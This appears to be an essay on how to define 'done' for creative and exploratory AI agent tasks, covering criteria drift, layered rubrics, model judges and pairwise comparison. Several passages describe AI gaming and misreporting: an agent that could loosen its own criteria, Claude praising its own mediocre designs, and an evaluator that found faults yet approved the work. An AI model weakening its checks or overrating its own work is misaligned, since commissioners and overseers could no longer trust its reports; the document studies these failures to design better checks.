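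People can disagree without noticing it, even about a much simpler task. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine software practitioners a prototype tool for writing automatic checks on language model outputs. The model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

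All nine participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One wanted the model to leave out a company mentioned as "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only the second participant's marks. Their disagreement wasn't visible in the written criterion, and naming one of them as the judge would have settled it.

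This objection also succeeds, but the judge has to spend time reading. At a minute each, an editor could read thirty sonnets in half an hour, while thirty drafts of the story would take her most of a working day. Naming a judge is therefore practical for very short work but soon becomes impractical for anything longer, unless she reads only a few drafts. The agent also learns little from her verdict about what to write next, unless she gives reasons.

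The verdict can also differ from what the judge thinks. One of the nine practitioners twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

For exploratory work, the named judge has a further disadvantage. The editor can read the whole story, but the commissioner of Task C sees only the agent's report, not the archive. She can say whether the findings interest her, but she can't say whether the agent left out better ones unless she reads the letters herself, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

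### The criteria form during the work

Even one judge, named in advance, may not know what she wants until she has seen some results. In Shankar and colleagues' study, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required every entity in the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. A third participant began to wonder, while marking, whether names taken from hashtags were acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

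People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants in their study who wrote their criteria first tended to regret it, and one said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in longer sessions, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs in front of them, and new outputs could bring new changes. They compare this with courts of law, where standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. Their study can't show whether they are right, because it involved nine experienced developers, one task and little time for repeated rounds. Still, picking names out of tweets is far easier to specify than a short story, so it would be surprising if the criteria for a story stayed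 fixed.

A study of art students suggests that settling the problem early may also be associated with weaker work. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi ran it in Chicago in the 1960s and described it in *The Creative Vision* (1976). According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, 31 students came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on an empty table and had an hour to draw them.

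About half the students chose their objects quickly and spent the rest of the hour developing their first idea. The others kept picking objects up, rearranging them, erasing and starting again. Some did this for as long as 50 minutes and had to rush to finish. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this problem finding, because the students were still working out what to draw. Art critics considered the problem finders' drawings more original and more attractive. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after they graduated and found that the problem finders had done far better as artists. Of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether.

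The study doesn't show that keeping the problem open made the drawings better. The students chose their own way of working, so the more talented ones may have explored more. The group was small, and success in the art world depends partly on the taste of people like the critics. Sawyer was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, and his accounts of the study differ in places. *Problem finding in art*, from the Dutch arts university HKU, reprints an earlier account in which the researchers followed up all 31 students. It also includes Sawyer's mention of a 1985 study that found the same pattern in young people's writing at school, which is closer to Task B.

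Agents may not work like art students, but the study illustrates what a contract would miss. All 31 students produced a drawing of objects from the set, so a script that checked for this would have accepted every drawing. A more detailed contract, written after the first five minutes, would have suited the students who already knew what they wanted to draw. The others would have had to break it or give up the better idea they had later.

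The obvious answer is to let people amend the contract as they learn. That works, but someone has to control who may amend what. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, describes rules that his team uses for coding agents, with the project's files divided into three groups:

| Group | What it contains | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Ordinary program code | Change it and measure the effect |
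| Propose | Files that cross a boundary of the assigned work | Record evidence and suggest a change, which a person then decides on |
| Frozen | The approved test requests, existing checks and scoring rules | Nothing |

The agent may add a check for a failure it has observed, but it may not weaken an existing check or lower a threshold. It also may not change a part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round, because it would then be judging its own repair by a measure it had just changed.

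These rules make it easy to tighten a contract and hard to loosen one. But the two practitioners who changed "every entity" to "most entities" had a good reason to loosen theirs. Under Kenny's rules, an agent could have collected the evidence for that change, but a person would have had to approve it. This seems right, because an agent that can relax its own criteria can finish any task by weakening them.

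Amending the contract therefore works, but it requires a person's attention during the run. The agent may have to wait for an answer, and it should keep its old drafts because one it discarded may be acceptable under the amended criteria. The commissioner also needs a record of which version of the contract the final work satisfied. The objection also supports part of the claim it was meant to refute, since the amended contract can be used to certify the finished story but didn't exist when the agent started writing.

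### Nobody can describe a new result beforehand

Magazine editors want stories they haven't already printed, and the commissioner of Task C wants to learn something she didn't know. A result can be new and still have a checkable condition. For the prime-number claim, we can write down the property a counterexample must have without knowing the number. Writing a condition becomes difficult when the property that makes a result valuable is itself a surprise. In Task C, the letter showing who paid for the bridge matters because it answers a question nobody had asked.

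The same thing happens in software when a team builds something it doesn't yet understand. Kenny writes that his team's early loops let an agent work until the tests passed, but that this failed for new product features because the tests covered only what the team already knew. A screen could look complete but store nothing. A test for that failure would be easy to write once someone had seen it.

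A contract can at least require the result to differ from known work. Let K be a collection of existing stories, and let d(x, k) measure how much the new story x differs from an existing story k. The contract could then require

d(x, k) ≥ δ for every k in K

where δ is the smallest difference the commissioner will tolerate. A script could compute this with one of the usual measures of similarity between texts. It would catch an agent that copied a story from a back issue, or one that presented a page of the town's published history as a discovery.

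A requirement that a new story differ from every story in K would also accept a page of random words. For the letters, the number of rainy Tuesdays in 1871 would pass as a new finding, because the published history probably doesn't include it. The requirement is therefore only a minimum, and it needs a second condition that the difference is worth having. To check that condition, the commissioner again depends on a judge whose criteria may change as she reads.

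Choosing K and δ is also difficult. An agent can compare its story only with stories it has access to, so a plot taken from an untranslated novel could pass. If δ is too high, the contract will reject a good ghost story for resembling other ghost stories. The magazine may well want some resemblance, since its readers buy it for a certain kind of fiction. The objection is right about copying, but a check for similarity doesn't replace a description of what the commissioner would value.

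### The work has no internal end

Some problems have a clear end point. A chess game ends at checkmate, and a mathematical puzzle ends when someone solves it. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called such problems "tame" and argued that problems of social policy are of a different kind, which they called "wicked".

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Reducing crime in a city, for example, could be a problem of policing, schools or jobs, and each description points to different solutions. These solutions are better or worse, whereas solutions to a tame problem are true or false, and they have no immediate or final test. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, so planners cannot tell from the problem itself when they have finished. They stop because the money has run out, the election is close, or the plan seems good enough.

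The lack of a stopping rule is connected with the fact that solutions are only better or worse. If a checkable condition settles the matter, the agent can stop once the condition is true. If drafts differ only in quality, the agent can always hope for a better one. Let q₁, q₂, … be the quality of each draft. The best of the first n drafts has quality

bₙ = max(q₁, …, qₙ)

bₙ never falls as n grows, because another draft may beat the best one so far but can't make it worse. The only reason not to write another is the resources it would use. This assumes that the agent keeps every draft and can tell which is best. The overbaked programs that Dex described came from loops that kept changing a single version, so extra passes could make it worse.

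A fixed limit, such as thirty drafts, two hours or twenty dollars, always ends a run, but reaching it doesn't show that any draft is good. The commissioner gets the best draft the agent could make and recognise within the limit, and she still has to decide whether to use it. She also has to set the limit before she knows how hard the task will be.

Creative work can still be good under an outside limit. In Sawyer's account, the art students each had an hour, and the critics preferred the drawings by those who spent most of it exploring.

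Creative work is also only partly a wicked problem. A city can't easily undo a motorway built through a neighbourhood, but an agent can delete a bad draft and lose only the work that went into it. Rittel and Webber were also writing about conflicts between groups of citizens who want different things, and they argued that a pluralistic society has no public good that everyone would recognise. A short story may have to satisfy only its editor.

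An exploratory task can be much larger than the amount of source material suggests. If the town's archive holds 2,000 letters, an agent can read them all, but the interesting facts may lie in connections between letters, such as a payment in one and a complaint about it in another. The letters form 1,999,000 pairs (2,000 × 1,999 / 2), and the agent could also consider groups of three or compare the letters with newspapers from the same years.

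### A sonnet, a website, a story and an archive

How much these features matter depends on the task. A sonnet for a friend's wedding is the easiest of the four tasks. The person who asked for it is the natural judge and can read many drafts, and the work has to end by the wedding. Her criteria may change when she sees the first few attempts, but she can say so at once. The contract needs only a check of the form, a deadline and a named reader, who makes all the difficult judgements.

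A script can check far more of a bakery's website redesign than of a sonnet. It can test whether every link works, each page loads within two seconds, and the text stands out clearly from its background. The owner can even measure a result she wants, which isn't possible for the sonnet. She could show the new site to half of her visitors for four weeks and require that they order at least ten percent more than the other half. But the agent can't run a four-week test after every turn, and a redesign could pass it by falsely warning that the bread is about to sell out.

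A method from Ma and colleagues that uses independent checking raised the share of design tasks passed from 20 to 80 percent on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that require both graphical programs and the command line. The gain doesn't show that such checking can settle questions of creative quality. In the design case they describe, the agent had to enlarge an image and compare the quality with that of a simpler method. The auditor could confirm that the comparison showed the right files in a real image editor. The evidence was sound, but its source didn't establish which image looked better. The benchmark also had its own named judge, a language model that scored the tasks.

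For the bakery, changing criteria will probably cause the most work. The owner may approve a plan for the home page, then realize when she sees the page that the opening hours should be at the top. Originality matters much less, since customers want to find the order button where they expect it. The owner and her business partner may also disagree about the site. The contract can name the owner as the judge, but her partner may still dislike the result.

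Task B has the same difficulties as the sonnet, and its drafts take much longer to read. The editor wants something new that also suits the magazine, but she can't read thirty drafts. If she reads one early draft and one late one, she can amend the contract once between the two readings. The agent has to choose among the other drafts by itself.

Task C is the hardest to write a contract for. The commissioner can set a budget, require accurate quotations and exclude facts already in the published history. She can read a preliminary report and say which subjects she wants to know more about. But she learns what to ask for only from what the agent chooses to show her. If the letter about the bridge isn't in the preliminary report, she has no reason to amend the contract to include it.

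Creative and exploratory tasks share most of the five features, but the objections to them don't cost the same in both.

| Feature of the task | Creative tasks | Exploratory tasks | What the objection achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many different results are acceptable | Applies, but is no obstacle by itself | Applies, but is no obstacle by itself | Succeeds completely, because a predicate can accept any number of results |
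| Quality depends on who judges | Applies strongly | Applies, and the judge can't see what the agent left out | Succeeds if the contract names a judge who has time to read |
| The criteria form during the work | Applies, especially once the commissioner sees a draft | Applies strongly, because the findings suggest the next questions | Succeeds if a person can approve amendments during the run |
| Nobody can describe a new result beforehand | Applies when originality matters, as in the story but hardly in the website | Applies strongly | Succeeds only against copies and known facts |
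| The work has no internal end | Applies to revision | Applies to interpretation, even after the agent has read everything | Ends the run but doesn't certify the result |

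## Graded criteria and a separate judge

An editor who can't read thirty drafts can give most of the reading to a judge, a person or model other than the one that did the work. She has to tell the judge what to look for, and she can do that with a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, often weighted.

Layered checking uses a mechanical check wherever one exists, compares factual claims with sources, and leaves the rest to the rubric. For the story in Task B, scripts can check the word count and detect copying from back issues. If the plot depends on a railway that ran through the town in 1871, the judge can look that up in a local history. The judge then uses the rubric for questions such as whether the ending works.

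### Three kinds of check on one piece of work

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, apply layered checking to 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, and prices change, so an answer key would soon be wrong. The researchers fix the standard in advance and leave the answer open. Before any agent starts, at least three people agree on the task's success criteria, 7.6 on average, and decide how to check each one. In one task, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studios to rent:

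| Check | What it covers | In the studio task |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests the submission | Arithmetic, consistency, file structure | The monthly and move-in costs are correct and within the user's limits |
| A model compares claims with the cited web pages | Facts | The listing shows the stated rent and availability date |
| A judge applies the rubric | Quality, and evidence that has to be weighed together | The recommendation makes the trade-offs clear enough to act on |

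The rubric divides each task's work into about four components, and the judge, GPT-5.4, scores each from 1 to 5. The people who wrote the task describe what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like, and these descriptions, called anchors, give the scores a fixed meaning. The judge receives the work, the anchors and the findings of the other two checks. A task passes if the weighted average is at least 85 percent of the maximum and no component scores below 3.

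Huang and colleagues let the judge decide how much each finding counts, so a failed check doesn't automatically fail the work. A cited page that won't load, for example, may matter little to the whole. The exception is the required file format, where any violation scores zero. A commissioner could add exceptions of her own. If the magazine never prints anything above 3,000 words, a longer story should fail, however much the judge likes it.

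Of 1,771 runs by 23 combinations of model and harness, 32.3 percent passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 54.55 percent each. These figures depend heavily on the pass mark. Across the 19 combinations in the main ranking, 54 percent of runs would pass at a mark of 75 percent, 32 percent at 85 and 7 percent at 95. For the same work, Opus 5.5 would be credited with completing 86 percent of the tasks at 75 and 12 percent at 95. The ranking of the agents hardly changes between 75 and 90, so the exact mark matters little when choosing an agent, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether a piece of work is done.

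To test the judge, two people scored 72 components from the same materials. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.63 between the judge and each person and was 0.64 between the two people. On this evidence, replacing one person with the judge model would have made little difference to the consistency of the scores.

The researchers also planted 472 errors in the agents' work, such as a changed price or a link to the wrong page of the right website. The layered method detected 91 percent of them, compared with 83 percent for a judge with the rubric but no separate checks and 81 percent for a judge with one general prompt. Its largest gain over the rubric alone was on changed values, where it detected 86 percent compared with 68. The layered method also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims, so a contract that treated every flag as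 a veto would reject some good work.

A verdict can also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same submissions after 30 days, the average score fell from 69 to 61 percent because the web pages behind the claims had changed. The commissioner of a studio recommendation therefore needs the check run on the day she intends to use the result.

The rubrics include needs that the user didn't state but would reasonably expect the agent to consider. In one task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't look up the local rules, which could rule out the plan. The rubric's writers could foresee this need because they understood what the buyer wanted to do. Someone writing a rubric for the town's old letters has no such plan to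 work from, and a judge that reads only the report can't see what the agent missed any better than the commissioner can.

### Looking at the work from another side

Visual work can look right in the picture the agent submits and still be wrong. In *BlenderWorld*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 223 tasks in Blender, an open-source program for making 3D models and scenes. The tasks range from rebuilding an exhibition booth from a reference image to making a sofa with exact measurements.

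The researchers used 2,651 yes-or-no criteria, about 12 per task. Language models drafted and reviewed the criteria, with some human review. A reviewing model that objected to a criterion had to give a counterexample, either valid work that the criterion would fail or faulty work that it would pass. In a completion contract, the first is a false rejection and the second is a false acceptance.

A separate agent then opens the finished project and renders eight new views of it. One judge examines the images, and another inspects the project file and can measure the objects in it. The image judge also rates eight qualities, such as realism and lighting, from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no criteria and the quality ratings each make up half of the final score.

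GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 79.9 out of 100, but it met every criterion on only 94 tasks, or 42.2 percent. It missed exactly one criterion on another 64 tasks. In art and animation, it scored 89.6 on the criteria but 64 on quality, so it mostly followed the instructions without making the result look good.

The extra views and measurements revealed faults that a single picture would not have shown. For a scene of two people inspecting a soybean field, Astra cut the people out of the reference photograph and placed them in the scene as flat cards. The cards looked fine from the submitted camera but could not be seen from the side.

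In the sofa task, the instructions asked for wooden legs 150 millimetres long, plus casters. Opus 5 wrote this down as 150 millimetres including the casters, so it made the wooden part 102 millimetres long. Its own check measured from the floor to the frame, found 150.0 millimetres and passed. The independent judge, which worked from the original instructions, measured the wood and failed it.

Fang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the preferences of three people for each of 150 pairs of works. In the 147 pairs where at least two people agreed, the judge's scores matched the majority preference 83 percent of the time. On the 70 pairs with similar scores, agreement fell to 69 percent. A lead of only a few points is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the higher-scoring draft.

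Combining the quality ratings with the yes-or-no criteria matched people's preferences more often than using either alone. The ratings by themselves matched in 80 percent of pairs, and the criteria in 73 percent. The criteria can catch problems such as short sofa legs, but an overall rating comes closer to what people like.

### A judge for web design

Both benchmarks grade work after the agent has finished. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described an experiment that used a judge while the agent was still working, to improve its web page designs. On its own, Claude usually produced safe, predictable layouts that worked but looked unremarkable. It also tended to praise its own work confidently when asked to assess it, even when the mediocre quality was obvious to a person.

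The engineer split the job between a generator, which built the page, and an evaluator, which judged it. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second tries to tell them from real examples. Both agents received the same four criteria:

- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood and identity.
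- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do telltale signs of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to design and originality. The exact weights were not published. The engineer calibrated the evaluator with examples that included detailed score breakdowns. This brought its judgement closer to the engineer's taste and reduced the drift in scores between rounds.

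The evaluator used Playwright, a tool that lets software control a web browser, to move through the live page and take screenshots. It scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then decided whether to refine its design or try a completely different style. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours.

The most striking result came from a request for a Dutch art museum's website. By the ninth round, the generator had made a polished, dark landing page, much as the engineer expected. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, art on the walls, and doorways that visitors used to move between galleries. A contract that ended the run at the first acceptable page could easily have stopped it before the tenth round.

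More rounds didn't always help, though. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, while the designs tended to become more complicated. The engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. This is another reason to keep every version, and the commissioner may want to look at more than the final one. It also suggests that calibration can be imperfect, because the engineer had tuned this evaluator to their own taste and still didn't always like the final version best.

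Even before the evaluator had judged anything, the first version of a page was noticeably better than one made without the criteria. But a phrase such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one look. A rubric that the agent can read is also an instruction, so a vivid phrase in it can narrow the work in a way the rubric's author didn't intend.

Separating the evaluator from the generator didn't remove the leniency by itself, because the evaluator was also a language model and still tended to judge language models' work generously. In later tests on complete programs, the engineer saw it find real faults, then conclude they were minor and approve the work. To correct this, the engineer read its logs, found judgements they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. The engineer found adjusting the evaluator much easier than making the generator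 critical of its own work.

This is one engineer's report, not a controlled trial. It doesn't give the number of runs, and no outside designers compared the pages blind. The engineer wrote the criteria, calibrated the evaluator and decided which pages were better. The report shows that the method can produce an unusual design, but not how often or how much of the gain comes from the evaluator.

### Agreeing on "done" for the next piece

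The engineer then applied the method to whole programs. A third agent, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product description. It left out technical detail because an early technical mistake could spread through everything built afterwards. But the evaluator couldn't test a description that general, so the generator and evaluator negotiated what the engineer called a sprint contract before each block of work.

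Before writing any code, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. Once the generator had built the program, the evaluator used it as a customer would and graded the result. Each criterion had a minimum score, and a block of work that fell below any of them failed and went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

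One request was for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned it into 16 features over ten blocks, and the contract for the third block alone had 27 criteria, all about the level editor. The finished program cost more than twenty times as much as a single agent's version, in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. The engineer could play the game in the more expensive version, though a wall in one level was too high to jump over.

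OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how a developer had Codex build a design tool over about 25 hours. A specification file contained a "done when" section, and a plan gave each milestone acceptance criteria and commands to run. Codex ran these checks itself and fixed what failed. The tool worked but wasn't ready for production. Commands can check whether a design tool exports a file correctly, but not whether its layout is pleasant to use.

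A sprint contract makes a small part of an open-ended task checkable. In Task B, the agent might propose that its next draft will make clear by the second page why the sister left home. The judge could agree to that goal and then check whether the draft meets it. The story still wouldn't have a completion predicate, but each draft would have a checkable goal.

However, the commissioner takes no part in this negotiation, so the contract can contain the wrong criteria, and the evaluator will then confirm that the generator met them. For example, the editor may not care why the sister left, even if the contract requires the story to explain it. She could prevent some of these mistakes by reading the first contract or two, which would take far less time than reading the drafts.

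The right amount of checking also changes as models improve. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the blocks and their contracts and had the evaluator review the whole program after the generator finished building it. One run, for a music production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that the record button didn't capture any sound and that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. It was less useful for judging musical taste because Claude can't hear.

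### Adding up the scores

A contract with several graded criteria needs a rule for turning the scores into one verdict. Suppose an evaluator scores a museum website out of 10 and gives it 4 for design, 3 for originality, 9 for craft and 9 for function. The numbers in this example are invented. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plain average must be at least 6 | (4 + 3 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 6.25 | Pass |
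| The weighted average must be at least 6, with weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 | 1.40 + 1.05 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 5.15 | Fail |
| Every score must be at least 5 | Design has 4 and originality has 3 | Fail |

Under the plain average, a bland page passes because it is tidy and easy to use. The weights prevent that here, but they still let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. If design rose from 4 to 6 and originality from 3 to 4, the page would pass with a weighted average of 6.2, but it would still fail the minimum of 5 on originality. A page that scores 5 on every criterion would meet the minimum even though it isn't good at anything.

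A contract can combine the two rules. If sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the work passes when

Σ wᵢsᵢ ≥ θ, and sᵢ ≥ m for every i

where θ is the pass mark and m the minimum. EverydayBench works this way, but its minimum rarely matters. Removing it would have changed the verdict on only 5 of 1,463 runs, because the pass mark is already so high. With four equally weighted components, a score of 2 on one of them reaches 85 percent only if the other three are perfect. The lower the pass mark, the more work the minimum does.

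Another option is to make some criteria essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for training models. The total score becomes zero if the work fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra merits can't compensate. For the story, "the plot makes sense" could be essential and "the title is memorable" an extra.

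Strict rules also make the judge more likely to reject good work by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of the criteria that a work meets, and its errors are independent, then flawless work judged on 12 criteria, about the number in a BlenderWorld task, will fail at least one of them 22 percent of the time. Some of the 64 works in which Astra missed a single criterion may therefore have been flawless. The judge may also have missed real faults.

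### Do model judges agree with readers?

On practical work, model judges can agree closely with people. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four experts score 50 tasks with the same rubrics as their model judges, and report a kappa of 0.93. Their benchmark includes jobs such as building a board game, where many criteria probably have an answer that anyone can see, which is less often true of fiction.

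*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the better of two human-written stories, using 2,480 pairs from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from a prompt. The better story was the one with clearly more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf model, agreeing with readers 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Small open models managed 56 to 60 percent. Models the researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78 percent.

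The trained models learned the taste of voters on one Reddit forum. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, which a literary magazine editor may not want. An editor could in principle train a judge on her own choices, but she is unlikely to have tens of thousands of them.

A test with professional evaluators gave a worse result. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models judged pairs of texts in English and Chinese and agreed with the human preference only 53.9 percent of the time on average, when chance would give 50 percent. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional writing evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the rubric consistently, then scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Both texts in a pair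 were grammatically correct, factually accurate and similar in length, so the judges could not use those qualities to choose between them.

The best ordinary model in that test still scored 68.7 percent on English texts, and the best specially trained one 81.8 percent, so the task isn't hopeless. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Higher agreement figures often come from broader definitions of good writing. *WritingBench* (2025) covers many kinds of writing, including business and technical texts, and uses a trained model to score each text from 1 to 10 against criteria written for that request. According to *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), this judge agrees with people 83 percent of the time on dimensions such as style, format and length. A script could check much of the format and length. For *Writer-R1* (2026), four experts and four model judges scored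 texts against the same WritingBench criteria, and some writing models' rankings depended on who judged.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared a model judge with human readers on 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, which was not a significant difference. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

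A contract for Task B that used this judge and required at least 4.5 for creativity would have accepted any of those 100 AI stories. The agent would stop after its first draft, with a perfect score as evidence that it had met the contract. The judge also couldn't help the agent choose between drafts, because they would all have the same score.

The judge gave the human stories different scores, so they show how well it could rank work. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because detail is easier to see on the page. The judge's creativity scores also followed elaboration more closely than any other quality, so it may have confused the two. The study used one judge for all the ratings, and a judge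 calibrated with examples might spread its scores more widely.

Automatic measures did no better. One of them, the Creativity Index, scores how derivative a text is. Tutone and colleagues found that its correlation with the readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07.

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had more success by measuring something else. At each step of a task, they sample ten possible continuations from a model and group those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of probability in group i, the variety of ideas is

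H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The measure is zero when all ten continuations mean the same thing, and it rises as their ideas become more varied. On 50 practical problems, it agreed moderately well (kappa = 0.56) with people's judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas. It could help an editor choose an inventive model for her agent, but it can't certify a story, because a model that produces many ideas may still write a stale one.

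When a model judges professional documents, its overall correlation with an expert can hide large differences between criteria. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares a patent attorney's scores with a model judge's scores for the same draft patents. The overall correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, but it was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the invention covers. A commissioner who relied on the overall figure would trust the judge on claim strength, where she most needs a lawyer.

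Adding a second model may not solve this. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two models from different companies judged literature reviews and agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every criterion, even where they agreed poorly with experts. The researchers suspect that both models favor fluent, well-formatted text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. It also cites evidence that a panel of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias, so a second model may help somewhat, but its agreement with the first shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

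### Longer texts and familiar prose

Researchers have long suspected model judges of favouring longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that this bias was tiny for all 21 judges on a standard set of questions, about a tenth of the size found in studies of 2023-era models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it depended on the model. Three judges favoured answers with added padding, Claude favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference either way. The two studies used different tests, so a commissioner can't assume that her judge is free of the bias, or that any bias favours longer answers. She can check by giving the judge a few drafts, each in two versions, one padded with empty sentences, and comparing the scores.

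Readers may have a similar preference. In the Reddit data, the more popular story was the longer one in 65 percent of pairs before Fein and colleagues removed pairs to balance the lengths. A judge they trained without this correction strongly preferred longer stories. For Task B, a narrow word limit leaves drafts little room to gain by being longer.

Judges may also favour text from their own family of models, but the effects measured in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) were small and differed in direction. Three judges compared feedback on stories written by different models. Gemma chose its own family 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did, and Llama 2.6 points more often, while Qwen chose its own 2.8 points less often.

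Such a preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may choose its own family's text on merit. Tutone and colleagues' study partly avoids this problem, since human readers scored the same stories and saw little difference in quality between the human and AI ones. The AI stories came from five different models, so the judge didn't prefer only its own writing and seems to have favored AI prose in general.

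A judge from another company would therefore remove any bias toward the agent's own model family, but it might still overrate the agent's prose because it favors machine-written text in general. In Task B, every draft comes from the same agent, so this bias would raise all the scores together. The ranking of the drafts would change little as long as the scores didn't all reach the maximum, but even a poor draft might clear the pass mark.

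## Comparison, expert panels and the commissioner's acceptance

If an automated judge gives every draft a 5, its scores don't help an editor choose which one to print. The editor can still have the judge or a person pick the better of two drafts, which requires no pass mark or agreement about what a 4 means.

### Comparing two works instead of scoring one

A reader who scores stories out of ten has to use their own scale and apply it consistently. Some readers are stricter than others, and one reader may become stricter over a long afternoon. If one editor gives two stories a 6 and a 7, and another gives them a 4 and a 5, their scores differ by two points, but both prefer the second story. Comparison uses only the preference, so the difference in strictness doesn't affect the result.

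The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns many such preferences into one score for each work. If work i has the score s_i and work j has the score s_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Two works with equal scores each win half the time. A work that leads by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88 percent. To find the scores, a researcher collects comparisons and picks the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The researcher doesn't have to compare every pair, because beating a strong opponent raises a work's score more than beating a weak one. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve in a different unit, with a lead of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

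The model assumes that the works can be placed on a single scale. If an editor prefers the ghost story to the comedy, the comedy to the romance and the romance to the ghost story, no set of scores fits her choices. She could easily choose that way if she judged one pair on plot and another on style.

A bigger limitation for a completion contract is that only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so you can't tell from the scores whether any of the works is good. Even if a story is hopeless, one of its thirty drafts will be the best. The commissioner can avoid this problem by including a work whose quality she already knows. For example, the editor might require that the new story be at least as good as the weakest one in her last issue. Comparing the two stories then gives a yes or a no.

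### What a reliable win rate costs

One comparison is weak evidence, because a reader may prefer the worse work on a given day. Suppose that someone wants to know whether agent X writes better stories than agent Y, and that X really would win 60 percent of comparisons. She accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The standard normal values for those two choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of comparisons she needs is

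n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

A bigger difference takes far fewer comparisons to detect. A 73 percent win rate takes about 35, while a 55 percent win rate takes about 780. The formula does not account for ties and assumes that the comparisons are independent.

Someone choosing between two agents can meet that assumption by running both on 194 different tasks. The editor in Task B has only the drafts from one run. If she compared the same two drafts 194 times, she would mostly repeat her first answer. She could ask 194 other readers, but at fifteen minutes a story, reading both drafts would take them 97 hours in total, and she would learn only which draft they liked.

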